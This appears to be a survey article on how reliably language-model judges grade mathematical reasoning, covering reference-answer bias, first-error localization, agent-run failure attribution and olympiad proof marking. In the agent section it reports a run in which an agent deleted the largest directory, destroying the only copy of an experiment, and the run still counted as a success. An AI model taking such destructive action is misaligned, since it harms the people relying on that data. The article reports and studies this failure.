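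The reference answer helped judges name the first false step exactly, as the last row of the table shows. But with the answer, they also placed their flag after the first false step in 35% of the flawed solutions, compared with 21% without it. A judge that works backward from a wrong answer would tend to make this mistake, although the experiment does not show that the judges did this.

In another condition, judges saw one step at a time, without the steps that followed. Their average balanced accuracy fell to 0.614, slightly below their score when they read the whole solution without a reference answer. Hiding the conclusion is therefore not enough to make a judge check the steps well. This setup also required a verdict on every step, which can produce more false alarms, as Tyen and colleagues found with GPT-4.

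### Changing only the reference answer

Wrong-answer solutions may contain more obvious errors than right-answer ones, so comparing them doesn't prove that the reference answer caused the difference. Yeadon and colleagues therefore tested seven of the judges on the same solutions, changing only the reference answer.

In the first test, judges graded 82 solutions with wrong answers and were told that those answers were correct. The average share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference answer and 39 points lower than with no reference answer. The false reference therefore led judges to pass solutions that they would have flagged without a reference answer.

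In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact step containing the error without a reference answer. The judges passed the solution in 2 of these cases when given the true answer, and in 98 when given the false answer that matched the solution.

Better judges were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no reference answer, but 19% when it was given a matching false reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

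The researchers then did the opposite with 50 sound solutions, giving the judges a wrong answer that another model had reached on the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 points. When judges flagged a solution they had previously passed, they blamed a step before the conclusion 83% of the time, although these solutions were labeled error-free.

The 83% is easy to overinterpret because the prompt said the reference answer was correct, which implied that the solution contained a mistake. Most steps come before the conclusion, so a judge guessing where the mistake was would usually pick an earlier step. The result is still a problem for anyone using the judge's explanation, because the judge will identify a specific step as false when none is.

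### When judges follow the reference and when they ignore it

Reference answers can make ordinary marking more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, and compared the average of their marks with human marks. The average error was 12.7% of the available marks without a reference solution, 8.3% with a correct one, and 31.6% with a deliberately false one. Even with the false solution, the averaged marks ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the human marks did, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.85 without a reference solution.

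These models could mark most of the questions reasonably well on their own, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they followed a false solution. The instructions probably contributed, because they told the models to compare each answer with the supplied solution and to be strict. A model that followed them would mark many correct answers wrong.

Other judges instead ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade by the reference they received, so the correct verdict was to accept an answer that matched the false reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the false references were drawn at random. GPT-5 followed the false references much more consistently, and its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8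 points.

Lee and colleagues found that judges were most likely to ignore the reference when it contradicted information they had learned well. This may partly explain why references had so much influence on the difficult physics questions, where a judge is often uncertain of the answer. The influence also depends on the model, and GPT-5's behavior in this test suggests that being better at following instructions can make a model easier to mislead with a wrong reference answer.

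### Is it a mistake to trust the reference?

Using a reliable reference answer to help judge the steps is sensible. Of the 237 physics solutions, 45% contained an error, but the rate was 16% among those with right answers and 100% among those with wrong answers. A judge should therefore lower its estimated probability of an error in the steps when the answer is right, and raise it to 100% when the answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues agree that relying on the reference is not necessarily irrational.

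This defense works best when the judge is unsure about a step, because a doubtful calculation is probably fine if the final answer is right. It works less well when the judge has found a definite mistake, because a false equation is still false when the final answer is right. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 98 abandoned findings were definite and how many were suspicions that happened to be correct.

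The stronger objection is that testing a judge only with reference answers overstates how well it grades reasoning without them. A judge may need to grade problems for which nobody has a reference answer, so it can't gain accuracy by comparing answers. On problems like these, its balanced accuracy would be about 0.64, compared with about 0.80 when it sees reference answers.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer to be wrong or physically defective for 16 of them. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the judge receives two matching wrong answers, the same situation that reduced flagging in the experiment.

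### What an evaluation should report

The simplest improvement is to test every judge both with and without a reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for right and wrong final answers, and recording whether the judge placed the error at the right step. Another easy test is to swap the reference answer while leaving the solution unchanged. If the verdict changes, the score measures trust in the reference as well as skill at checking.

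*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,530 university-level science and engineering solutions that experts labeled twice, once for the final answer and once for the answer and reasoning together. Model judges see the reference answer and receive a separate score for each type of judgment. With extended reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88.2% on final answers and 82.3% on the combined judgment, while GPT-5 scored 90.2% and 88.1%. The gap between the two models was therefore wider on the combined judgment (5.8 points) than on final answers (2.0 points).

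But even the combined score rewards comparing answers. Wang and colleagues report that 17% of the responses in an initial collection had a right answer and a flawed derivation. If the share in the benchmark is similar, a program that compared answers perfectly without reading any derivation would score about 83%, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.5. To tell whether a judge had read the steps, readers would need two separate figures, its score on flawed solutions with right answers and the share of sound solutions it passes.

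For measures such as CoT-Pass@k, Taşaltı and colleagues propose that whoever introduces a judge should publish how it grades solutions with inserted errors but correct final answers. They also recommend reporting scores with and without the judge side by side, at more than one token limit. Both take little work, and the inserted-error test needs only a few hundred solutions, though it would be more informative if it included serious errors in the argument as well as altered digits.

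## Noticing an error and finding where it is

A judge can flag a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Suppose a ten-step solution has a sign error in step 7, and the judge rejects it because step 2 needs more explanation. The judge would get full credit on a test that only checks whether it detects flawed solutions, but anyone who used the judge's report to fix the solution would start in the wrong place.

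This would count as a failure on a localization test, where the judge has to identify the first wrong step. Such a test is also harder to pass by luck, since a judge that rejects every ten-step solution and guesses the step at random will pick the right one only a tenth of the time.

### The first wrong step

An example from *ProcessBench* shows how hard it can be to label the steps that follow an error. The problem is to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos(−28°). The next step replaces this with cos 28°, because an angle and its negative have the same cosine.

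That last rule is true, and the solution applies it correctly, but the step leads to 28 when the right answer is 152. One grader could pass the step as a valid inference, and another could fail it for continuing a false line of reasoning. Both should agree that the first error is the false rule before it.

Even experts often disagree about where the first error is. Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled each *ProcessBench* solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts gave the same label. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 67% for grade-school problems and 48% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. For sound solutions, the figures were 96% and 80%. The benchmark is probably easier than ordinary grading because it leaves out the most disputed solutions.

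The labels also show that solutions with correct final answers contained errors more often on harder problems. The share with an error was 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH benchmark, 32.2% for an olympiad set and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. These solutions came from open models of 2024, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

When *ProcessBench* appeared in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 on its combined score for flawed and sound solutions, GPT-4o averaged 61.9, and the best process reward model averaged 56.5. These scores are now outdated. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses open-ended problems in frontier mathematics. It scores judges separately on labeling every step, grading the whole solution and naming the first error, which reveals when a judge can detect errors but not locate them. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

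### Planted errors in short solutions

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) measured detection and localization on the same 450 mathematics solutions. People had approved every step of these solutions. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each so that it no longer followed from the steps before it, for example by changing "add 19*x*" to "subtract 19*x*". The other steps and the final answer stayed the same, so the test is close to one of finding flaws behind correct answers. The solutions were short, with a median of 13 steps.

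Three judges read each full solution and either named the wrong step or reported no error. They also read the original versions, which provide a false-alarm rate.

| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Exact step named | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The high figures in the first column are less impressive alongside those in the last. GPT-4.1 flagged more than half of the error-free solutions, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.67, compared with 0.77 for o4-mini. Some of the flags on altered solutions must also have been false alarms, raised without finding the actual error. The localization score removes most of these.

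When the judges flagged an altered solution, between 76% and 81% of their answers were within two steps of the error. That could be close enough for a person who intends to read that part of the solution anyway.

In a simpler version of the test, the judges were given the solution only up to the altered step and had to classify whether that step followed. o4-mini caught 92.0% of the altered steps and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the original ones. It caught 93% of the alterations that changed only a number and 95% of those that changed only an operator, such as a plus sign, compared with 81% of moderate rewrites. The 81% figure comes from just 37 cases, but there is no sign that small edits were harder to detect. The steps that o4-mini missed tended to contain fewer mathematical symbols for their length.

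These results differ sharply from those of Taşaltı and colleagues, whose judges did no better than chance at noticing a changed number in the middle of a solution. Many of the solutions in that study were much longer, and the judges had to grade the whole solution instead of answering a question about one step. A judge that can check a step when asked about it may still overlook it in a long solution.

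Missing steps are a separate difficulty because there is no wrong step to name. Mittal and Arike deleted steps from the same solutions and had the judges score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the judges' average scores were still between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference scores averaged 2.2, but they are a rough standard because they came from GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps.

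### How false alarms accumulate

Long solutions give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a judge passes each sound step with probability *p*, and its verdicts on different steps are independent. It then passes a sound solution of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.98, the judge passes a sound 10-step solution 82% of the time but a sound 40-step solution only 45% of the time. To pass the 40-step solution 90% of the time, it would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one in 380 sound steps.

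False alarms also hurt localization. Suppose the same judge catches 80% of real errors, and a 40-step solution has its only error at step 20. The judge flags something in the solution about 91% of the time. But it reaches step 20 without a false alarm only 68% of the time, so step 20 is its first flag in 54% of cases. In another 32%, it flags a correct step first. A judge that recognizes most of the errors it reaches can therefore have a high detection rate but a mediocre localization rate.

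A judge's verdicts on the steps of a real solution are not independent. A judge that has misunderstood a problem may object to several steps in one solution and to none in the next, which leaves more sound solutions without any flag than independent errors would. In *C2-Faith*, o4-mini raised false alarms on 10.4% of steps. If these were independent, it would flag about 76% of sound 13-step solutions, but it flagged 40.4% of sound solutions. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures are 79% and 54.9%. The comparison is rough because the judges gave one verdict on a whole solution instead of thirteen separate ones. Still, both judges raised false alarms on whole solutions about four or five times as often as on single steps.

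### Giving the judge a worked solution

A judge might fail to locate an error because it can't solve the problem. If so, a worked solution should help a lot. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this with six models on two sets of solutions. Every solution contained an error, so the judges only had to find where it first occurred.

Each judge worked under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem and the flawed solution. In the second, it also saw a correct solution. In the third, it used the correct solution to fix the flawed one, keeping the original method and changing as little as possible. It then used this corrected version to look for the error. The table shows how often four of the judges identified the first wrong step on the harder set, which uses competition problems. Random guessing would score 9.5%.

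| Judge | No worked solution | Worked solution | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The worked solution helped, but all six judges still located fewer than half of the errors. GPT-4o's score on grade-school problems rose from 54.5% to 63.6% with the worked solution and to 64.6% with the corrected version. These models are old, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

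The corrected version probably helps because it follows the same route as the flawed solution, so the first difference between them should be the error. A worked solution may solve the problem in a different way. In one example, it has three steps, while the flawed solution has six and introduces an unknown *x*. A judge comparing these two has to match up their steps before it can find where they diverge.

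This depends on the model fixing the actual error. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, often left the first error in place and added false steps later to reach the worked solution's answer. In one published case, it got the faulty step right when it solved the problem by itself. Srivatsa and colleagues also found only a weak link between being able to solve a problem and being able to locate the error in someone else's attempt.

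The type of error affected which step the judges named. When the error was a misreading of the question, they tended to name a step well after it. A solution based on a misreading can be consistent for several steps before its results become implausible.

### Mistakes in long agent runs

The problem is even harder with agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps using tools such as a search engine or a computer terminal. A finished task can hide a mistake, just as a correct final answer can. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The run counted as a success, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

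In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. Steps that follow from a mistake all count as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated part of the task. This rule makes labeling more consistent, but it also lets a judge get many labels right by noticing that a run has gone wrong, without knowing which step introduced the mistake.

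The best of 20 judges, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, labeled 81.6% of steps correctly. It identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. The 81.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that called every step helpful would have scored roughly 63%, based on the published shares of each label.

Rahman and colleagues tested six judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on software and computer-use tasks that took about 30 steps on average and up to 200. The best score for identifying the first mistake was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer. The judges were better at deciding whether a run had failed, but each one either flagged too many successful runs or missed too many failed ones.

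Ambiguous labels are unlikely to explain such low scores, since two people who independently labelled the first mistake agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.73). On a different set of 126 failed runs in *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 45.2%, the best result among the leading models tested. That test cut long steps to 1,500 characters, which shortened at least one step in 108 of the runs and may have removed some of the evidence.

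### Whether judges guess too early or too late

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of an agent playing a text game about finding household objects and putting them somewhere. Each run had 30 steps and one mistake that the benchmark's creators had induced. In one run, the agent picked up a CD because it decided that was close enough to a cellphone. GPT-4.1 identified the step with the mistake in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

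When the judges were wrong, they usually chose a step that came too late. GPT-4.1 did this in 87 of its 128 wrong answers and Claude Sonnet 5 in 105 of its 133, and those late answers were typically eight steps past the mistake. In *C2-Faith*, by contrast, the judges' answers were on average 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early.

The difference may come from how the two studies were designed. Mittal and Arike changed one step and left the rest of the solution unchanged, so the error had no consequences for a judge to notice. They suggest that judges stopped at the first step that looked suspicious, which would usually be a false alarm if it came before the altered step. In an agent run, a mistake changes what happens next, and its effects can be easier to notice than the mistake itself. For example, it is easier to see that an agent has gone wrong when it carries a CD to the desk than when it reasons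 its way into picking the CD up.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, similarly distinguish the step that introduces an error from the step that exposes it. They argue that a judge reading the steps in order can accept a plausible false step and object only when a later step conflicts with it. They cite *ProcessBench* and DeltaBench, another benchmark of first errors, as evidence that even strong judges find this kind of checking hard.

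Random guessing is another possible explanation. The altered steps in *C2-Faith* were, on average, slightly past the middle of the solution, so a random guess would more often be early than late. If most of the mistakes in the text game came in the first half of the run, random guesses there would more often be late. Neither study compares the judges' wrong answers with random guesses.

Xu and Gao mainly worry that errors planted by researchers can leave traces. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at exactly the step with the mistake, because of how the creators built the benchmark. A simple program that scored the words of each step separately found the mistake in all 311 runs. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps.

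GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had no such training and lost at most 9 points, so their scores seem to reflect some reading of the run. Their results also depended on the type of mistake. GPT-4.1 located only 8 of the 53 mistakes in which the agent got stuck in a loop, but 175 of the other 257 with written reasoning. People could disagree about which repetition of a harmless action first counts as a mistake, so some of its wrong answers may be reasonable.

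### When a person checked GPT-5.6

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much more favorable result in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*. They studied whether a model's internal signals reveal where its reasoning is uncertain, and needed to know where each solution first went wrong. GPT-5.6 labeled these first errors, and a human inspector checked some of the labels.

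| What the inspector checked | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong step in a solution that GPT-5.6 had flagged | 180 | 93.9% |
| Solution in which GPT-5.6 had found no error | 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Verdict on a single rewritten step | 80 | 97.5% |

The inspector also found that all 180 flagged solutions contained an error. With this many cases, the true rate of agreement on the first wrong step is probably between 89% and 97%, which is enough to show that the inspector rarely disagreed. But because GPT-5.6 had flagged all 180, the sample measures how often its flags were right, not how many errors it missed.

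Only the 30 approved solutions provide evidence about errors that GPT-5.6 missed, and 30 is too few to be conclusive. If one in ten of all the solutions GPT-5.6 approved contained an error, a sample of 30 would still contain at most one flawed solution about 18% of the time.

The procedure may also have raised the agreement. The inspector read the step GPT-5.6 had chosen, then checked the preceding steps for an earlier error. This is quicker than searching from scratch, but a person who already has a plausible answer may search less carefully. In *ProcessBench*, experts chose the step without a suggestion, and the first three experts all agreed on only 59% of the flawed solutions to MATH problems. Wen and colleagues drew half of their 180 solutions from the same source, and their inspector accepted GPT-5.6's choice for 91% of them. Three people have more chances to disagree than one person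 and a model, which explains part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

Fan and colleagues tested directly for this kind of influence. Their annotators, who had seen labels suggested by three models, agreed with each other on 89.1% of steps. A separate group labeled 100 of the runs without suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions did not introduce much bias. The five-point drop is small, but a modest bias would also produce a drop of that size. Their annotators had more reason to think for themselves than Wen and colleagues' inspector did with a single model, because three models can contradict each other.

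The task was also fairly easy for a model like GPT-5.6. The checked solutions came from three models with seven or eight billion parameters and answered MATH problems and logic puzzles. Wen and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 to label solutions to harder, graduate-level science questions, but none of these were among the 180 checked cases. They note that flawed solutions with correct final answers were uncommon in their data, so the 93.9% mostly covers errors that led to a wrong answer. A more informative check would use solutions with correct answers and have the inspector mark the first wrong step before seeing which step the model chose.

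## Grading full proofs against expert marks

A proof problem usually states its conclusion. If the task is to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root, every solution ends by claiming that it has one, whether or not the argument works. A judge has no final answer to check, so it has to assess the argument. A flawed proof is therefore much like a flawed solution with a correct answer.

Some competition problems ask for an answer, such as all the integers with a certain property. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that guessing such an answer is often much easier than deriving it. Computers can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but people write most proofs in ordinary language. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent competitions, relied on human experts to mark proofs because automated grading was not good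 enough.

### Marks from 0 to 7

Olympiad markers give each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7. A complete proof earns 7, and one with a small error might earn 6. A marking scheme lists the parts of the argument that earn points and the penalties for particular faults.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) gives an example marking scheme for a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A solver earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots. A proof with a flaw in the last part can earn at most 5 points, a minor gap costs 1 point, and checking a few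 examples earns nothing.

To give partial credit, a judge has to find the flaw and then decide how much of the argument still holds. Experts can differ on both. Ma and colleagues had at least two people mark 41% of the proofs in their study, and the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Many studies measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For marks *i* and *j*, the penalty is *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²/49, and

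κ = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ.

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the share of proofs that the expert marked *i* and the judge marked *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance if the expert and the judge each kept their own overall distribution of marks. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 2, 5 and 7, and a judge gives them 3, 4, 6 and 7. The gaps are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the average squared gap is 3.5. Pairing every expert mark with every judge mark gives an average squared gap of 12. Kappa is therefore 1 − 3.5/12, or 0.71. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is above 0.99 because the judge's marks rise almost in a straight line with the expert's. Kappa is lower because it also falls when the judge marks weak proofs too generously.

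### What a marking scheme adds

Luong and colleagues built IMO-GradingBench from 1,000 model-written proofs that experts had marked. The proofs fall into four categories of roughly equal size: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The models grading them see only the problem and the proof. The most accurate of the five models tested, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 25% for random guessing.

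The same researchers report much better results for ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. For 14 models on two sets of 30 problems, the models' average scores from ProofAutoGrader and from human graders had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93. Averaging largely cancels out errors on individual proofs. Luong and colleagues attribute the better results partly to this and partly to the reference solution and guidelines. They still recommend that humans check individual marks.

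ProofBench, a dataset by Ma and colleagues, contains 435 proofs by three models for 145 problems from six competitions. Six judges marked the proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither, which isolates the effect of this extra material. The table shows how far their marks were from the experts' on average, in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
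|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. For every judge except o3, adding the reference solution to the scheme made the marks slightly worse. o3 was within one point of the experts on 76.5% of proofs when given both, up from 49.5% with neither.

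Most of the improvement came from marking weak proofs less generously. Without extra material, o3 overmarked proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Ma and colleagues suggest that a judge without a marking scheme or a reference solution has trouble telling how far a proof has progressed.

Part of the gain may have come from giving the judges the same marking schemes the experts used. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its agreement with the experts fell. A judge's score on ProofBench therefore depends partly on whether its marking scheme values each step as the experts' scheme does.

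The best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five marks from o3, which is given both the marking scheme and the reference solution. Its average error is 0.93 points. It was also good at choosing between proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and the ones ProofGrader chose had an average expert mark of 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average of 4.62, while the proofs chosen by an o3 judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48.

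Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's marks differed substantially from the experts'. Sometimes ProofGrader treated a fatal logical error as a minor gap. It also rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. In other cases it marked too low, for example by deducting points twice for one flaw.

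### Partial credit in a single pass

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can separate complete proofs from flawed ones and still give inaccurate marks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark two sets of proofs. The first contained Gemini's own solutions to 90 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlists. Experts had marked these solutions on a four-point scale. The second set, from MathArena, contained proofs by 12 models. So many of these had earned zero that the researchers kept only about one in seven of the zeros.

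Gemini read each proof, listed its errors and gave a mark in a single pass. It usually gave complete proofs a 6 or 7 and flawed ones less, but almost never went below 3, even for proofs that made no progress. Kappa was 0.43 on the shortlist problems and 0.36 on the MathArena proofs. On the MathArena set, only 32% of Gemini's marks were within one point of the expert mark, whereas giving every proof the most common mark would have achieved 56%.

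Most proofs in both sets were either complete or nearly worthless, which made it easier to tell good proofs from bad ones. The finding that a single pass reliably flags wrong proofs may not hold in a set where most proofs are nearly right.

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble with partial credit because a judge may be able to solve a problem in its own way but not complete the approach a student started, so it can't tell how close the student came. Their remedy, RefGrader, first groups human solutions from an online forum by method and picks the group closest to the student's proof. It then divides a solution from that group into steps, distributes the 7 points among them and marks the proof against this scheme.

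| Method | Kappa, shortlist | Kappa, MathArena |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| With a similar reference solution | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| With a marking scheme derived from it | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| With points based on milestones | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Averaging several single-pass marks did not produce a consistent gain, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. These results also partly address the concern about ProofBench, because RefGrader wrote its own marking schemes instead of using the experts', and agreement still rose substantially.

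### Errors planted to cost a known number of points

Most of these proofs contain errors the models made on their own. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses proofs with planted errors, as other researchers have done with ordinary solutions. The team took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, chose a random target mark for each copy, and damaged enough of the proof to bring it down to that mark under the marking scheme.

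The result, Trojan-Bench, has 48 human-marked proofs. The researchers recorded 71 planted errors:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 |
| Misapplied theorem | 18 |
| Conceptual error, such as a wrong construction | 12 |
| Slip in a calculation | 8 |
| Incomplete justification | 6 |

Two experts marked the proofs independently. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Experts probably agree more often when they only pass or fail a proof. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement for the Open Proof Corpus, which uses pass-or-fail marks.

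Twenty models marked the proofs using the reference solution and marking scheme, and most also marked them without either. Each model marked every proof 16 times, and the table shows results for the average of those marks, rounded to a whole number. Bias is how many points too high (+) or too low (−) the model marked on average.

| Judge | Kappa with material | Bias with material | Kappa without | Bias without |
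|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | +0.44 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

No model matched the agreement between the experts. The highest kappa for any model was 0.69 with the extra material and 0.53 without it. Ospanov and colleagues mention 0.70 as an acceptable level for automated scoring in general education and consider it a conservative minimum for olympiad marking.

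The extra material helped on average, but it led several judges to give much higher marks and made some of the smaller judges less accurate. Ospanov and colleagues think that small models award most of the points for each line of the marking scheme because the proof superficially resembles that line.

The scheme and reference solution affected GPT-5's marking differently on the two datasets. On ProofBench, they reduced its over-marking from 1.03 points to 0.30. On Trojan-Bench, they moved its marks from 0.63 points too low to 0.98 too high, probably because a damaged copy of the reference solution still matches it almost everywhere. Comparing a proof with the reference can expose an attempt that makes no progress, but it can also make a nearly identical proof with one broken step look better than it is.

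A judge without the material may give low marks without having found the planted errors. If it finds one serious error, real or imagined, it might give a very low mark because it has no scheme for crediting the remaining steps. All seven of the study's measures compare marks, so a judge can also score well by deducting the right number of points for the wrong reason.

The small number of proofs makes the comparison with experts uncertain. If we treat kappa like an ordinary correlation, the rough 95% intervals are 0.61 to 0.86 for the experts and 0.51 to 0.81 for the best model. The true uncertainty is probably greater because the 48 proofs cover only six problems. The team that planted the errors also assigned the marks, which may have raised agreement between the experts. The researchers did not test GPT 6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, which might have done better than the models in the study.

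To produce more proofs, Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors into solutions from four competitions and revise them until the errors matched a target mark. Experts checked 50 of these proofs, and their marks agreed with the targets at a kappa of 0.78. These proofs could provide a larger test, but they were somewhat easier for judges to mark than the human-made ones.

### Choosing a mark with a bandit algorithm

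Ospanov and colleagues also propose MABGrader, which treats choosing a mark as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best. Each mark from 0 to 7 is a machine. The model first writes a justification for every mark. The same model then acts as a critic and rates how fair a mark is from 1 to 5, and the program converts this rating to a reward from 0 to 1.

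The program tries each mark once. After that, it picks the mark *g* with the highest value of

average reward of *g* + *c*√(2 ln *t* / *N*),

where *t* is the number of the round and *N* is how often the program has already tried *g*. The second term favors marks with few ratings. With the researchers' setting of *c* = 0.25, a mark with two ratings that average 0.75 has a value of 1.13 in round ten. A mark with a single rating of 0.5 has a value of 1.04, so the program would return to the better-rated mark. The procedure stops after 16 rounds, eight of which go to trying every mark once.

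The next table compares MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 marks, using the ProofGrader prompt. Every judge had the reference solution and marking scheme.

| Judge | Kappa, vote | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |
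| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |

The 26.4% gain over ProofGrader that Ospanov and colleagues report is the average of the four percentage gains in kappa. The best judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, showed no gain, and averaging its 16 marks gave a higher kappa of 0.69.

Much of the gain for the other judges seems to come from less generous marking. Making the model defend low marks as well as high ones may counteract its tendency to give too many points. But less generous marks are not always much more accurate. Kimi K2.5's bias almost disappeared, but its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, fell only from 2.84 to 2.65 points. With 48 proofs, the size of these gains is uncertain. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet mark a proof of a new result.

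### Claude Opus 5 at the 2026 olympiad

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a more favorable result for model judges. Claude Opus 5 wrote four proofs for each of the six 2026 IMO problems. A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, which Anthropic checked against public solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then judged each proof independently, and a proof counted as correct only if all three approved it.

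The panel accepted all 24 proofs. Human experts marked one proof per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. The total of 42 points was well above the 29 needed for a gold medal.

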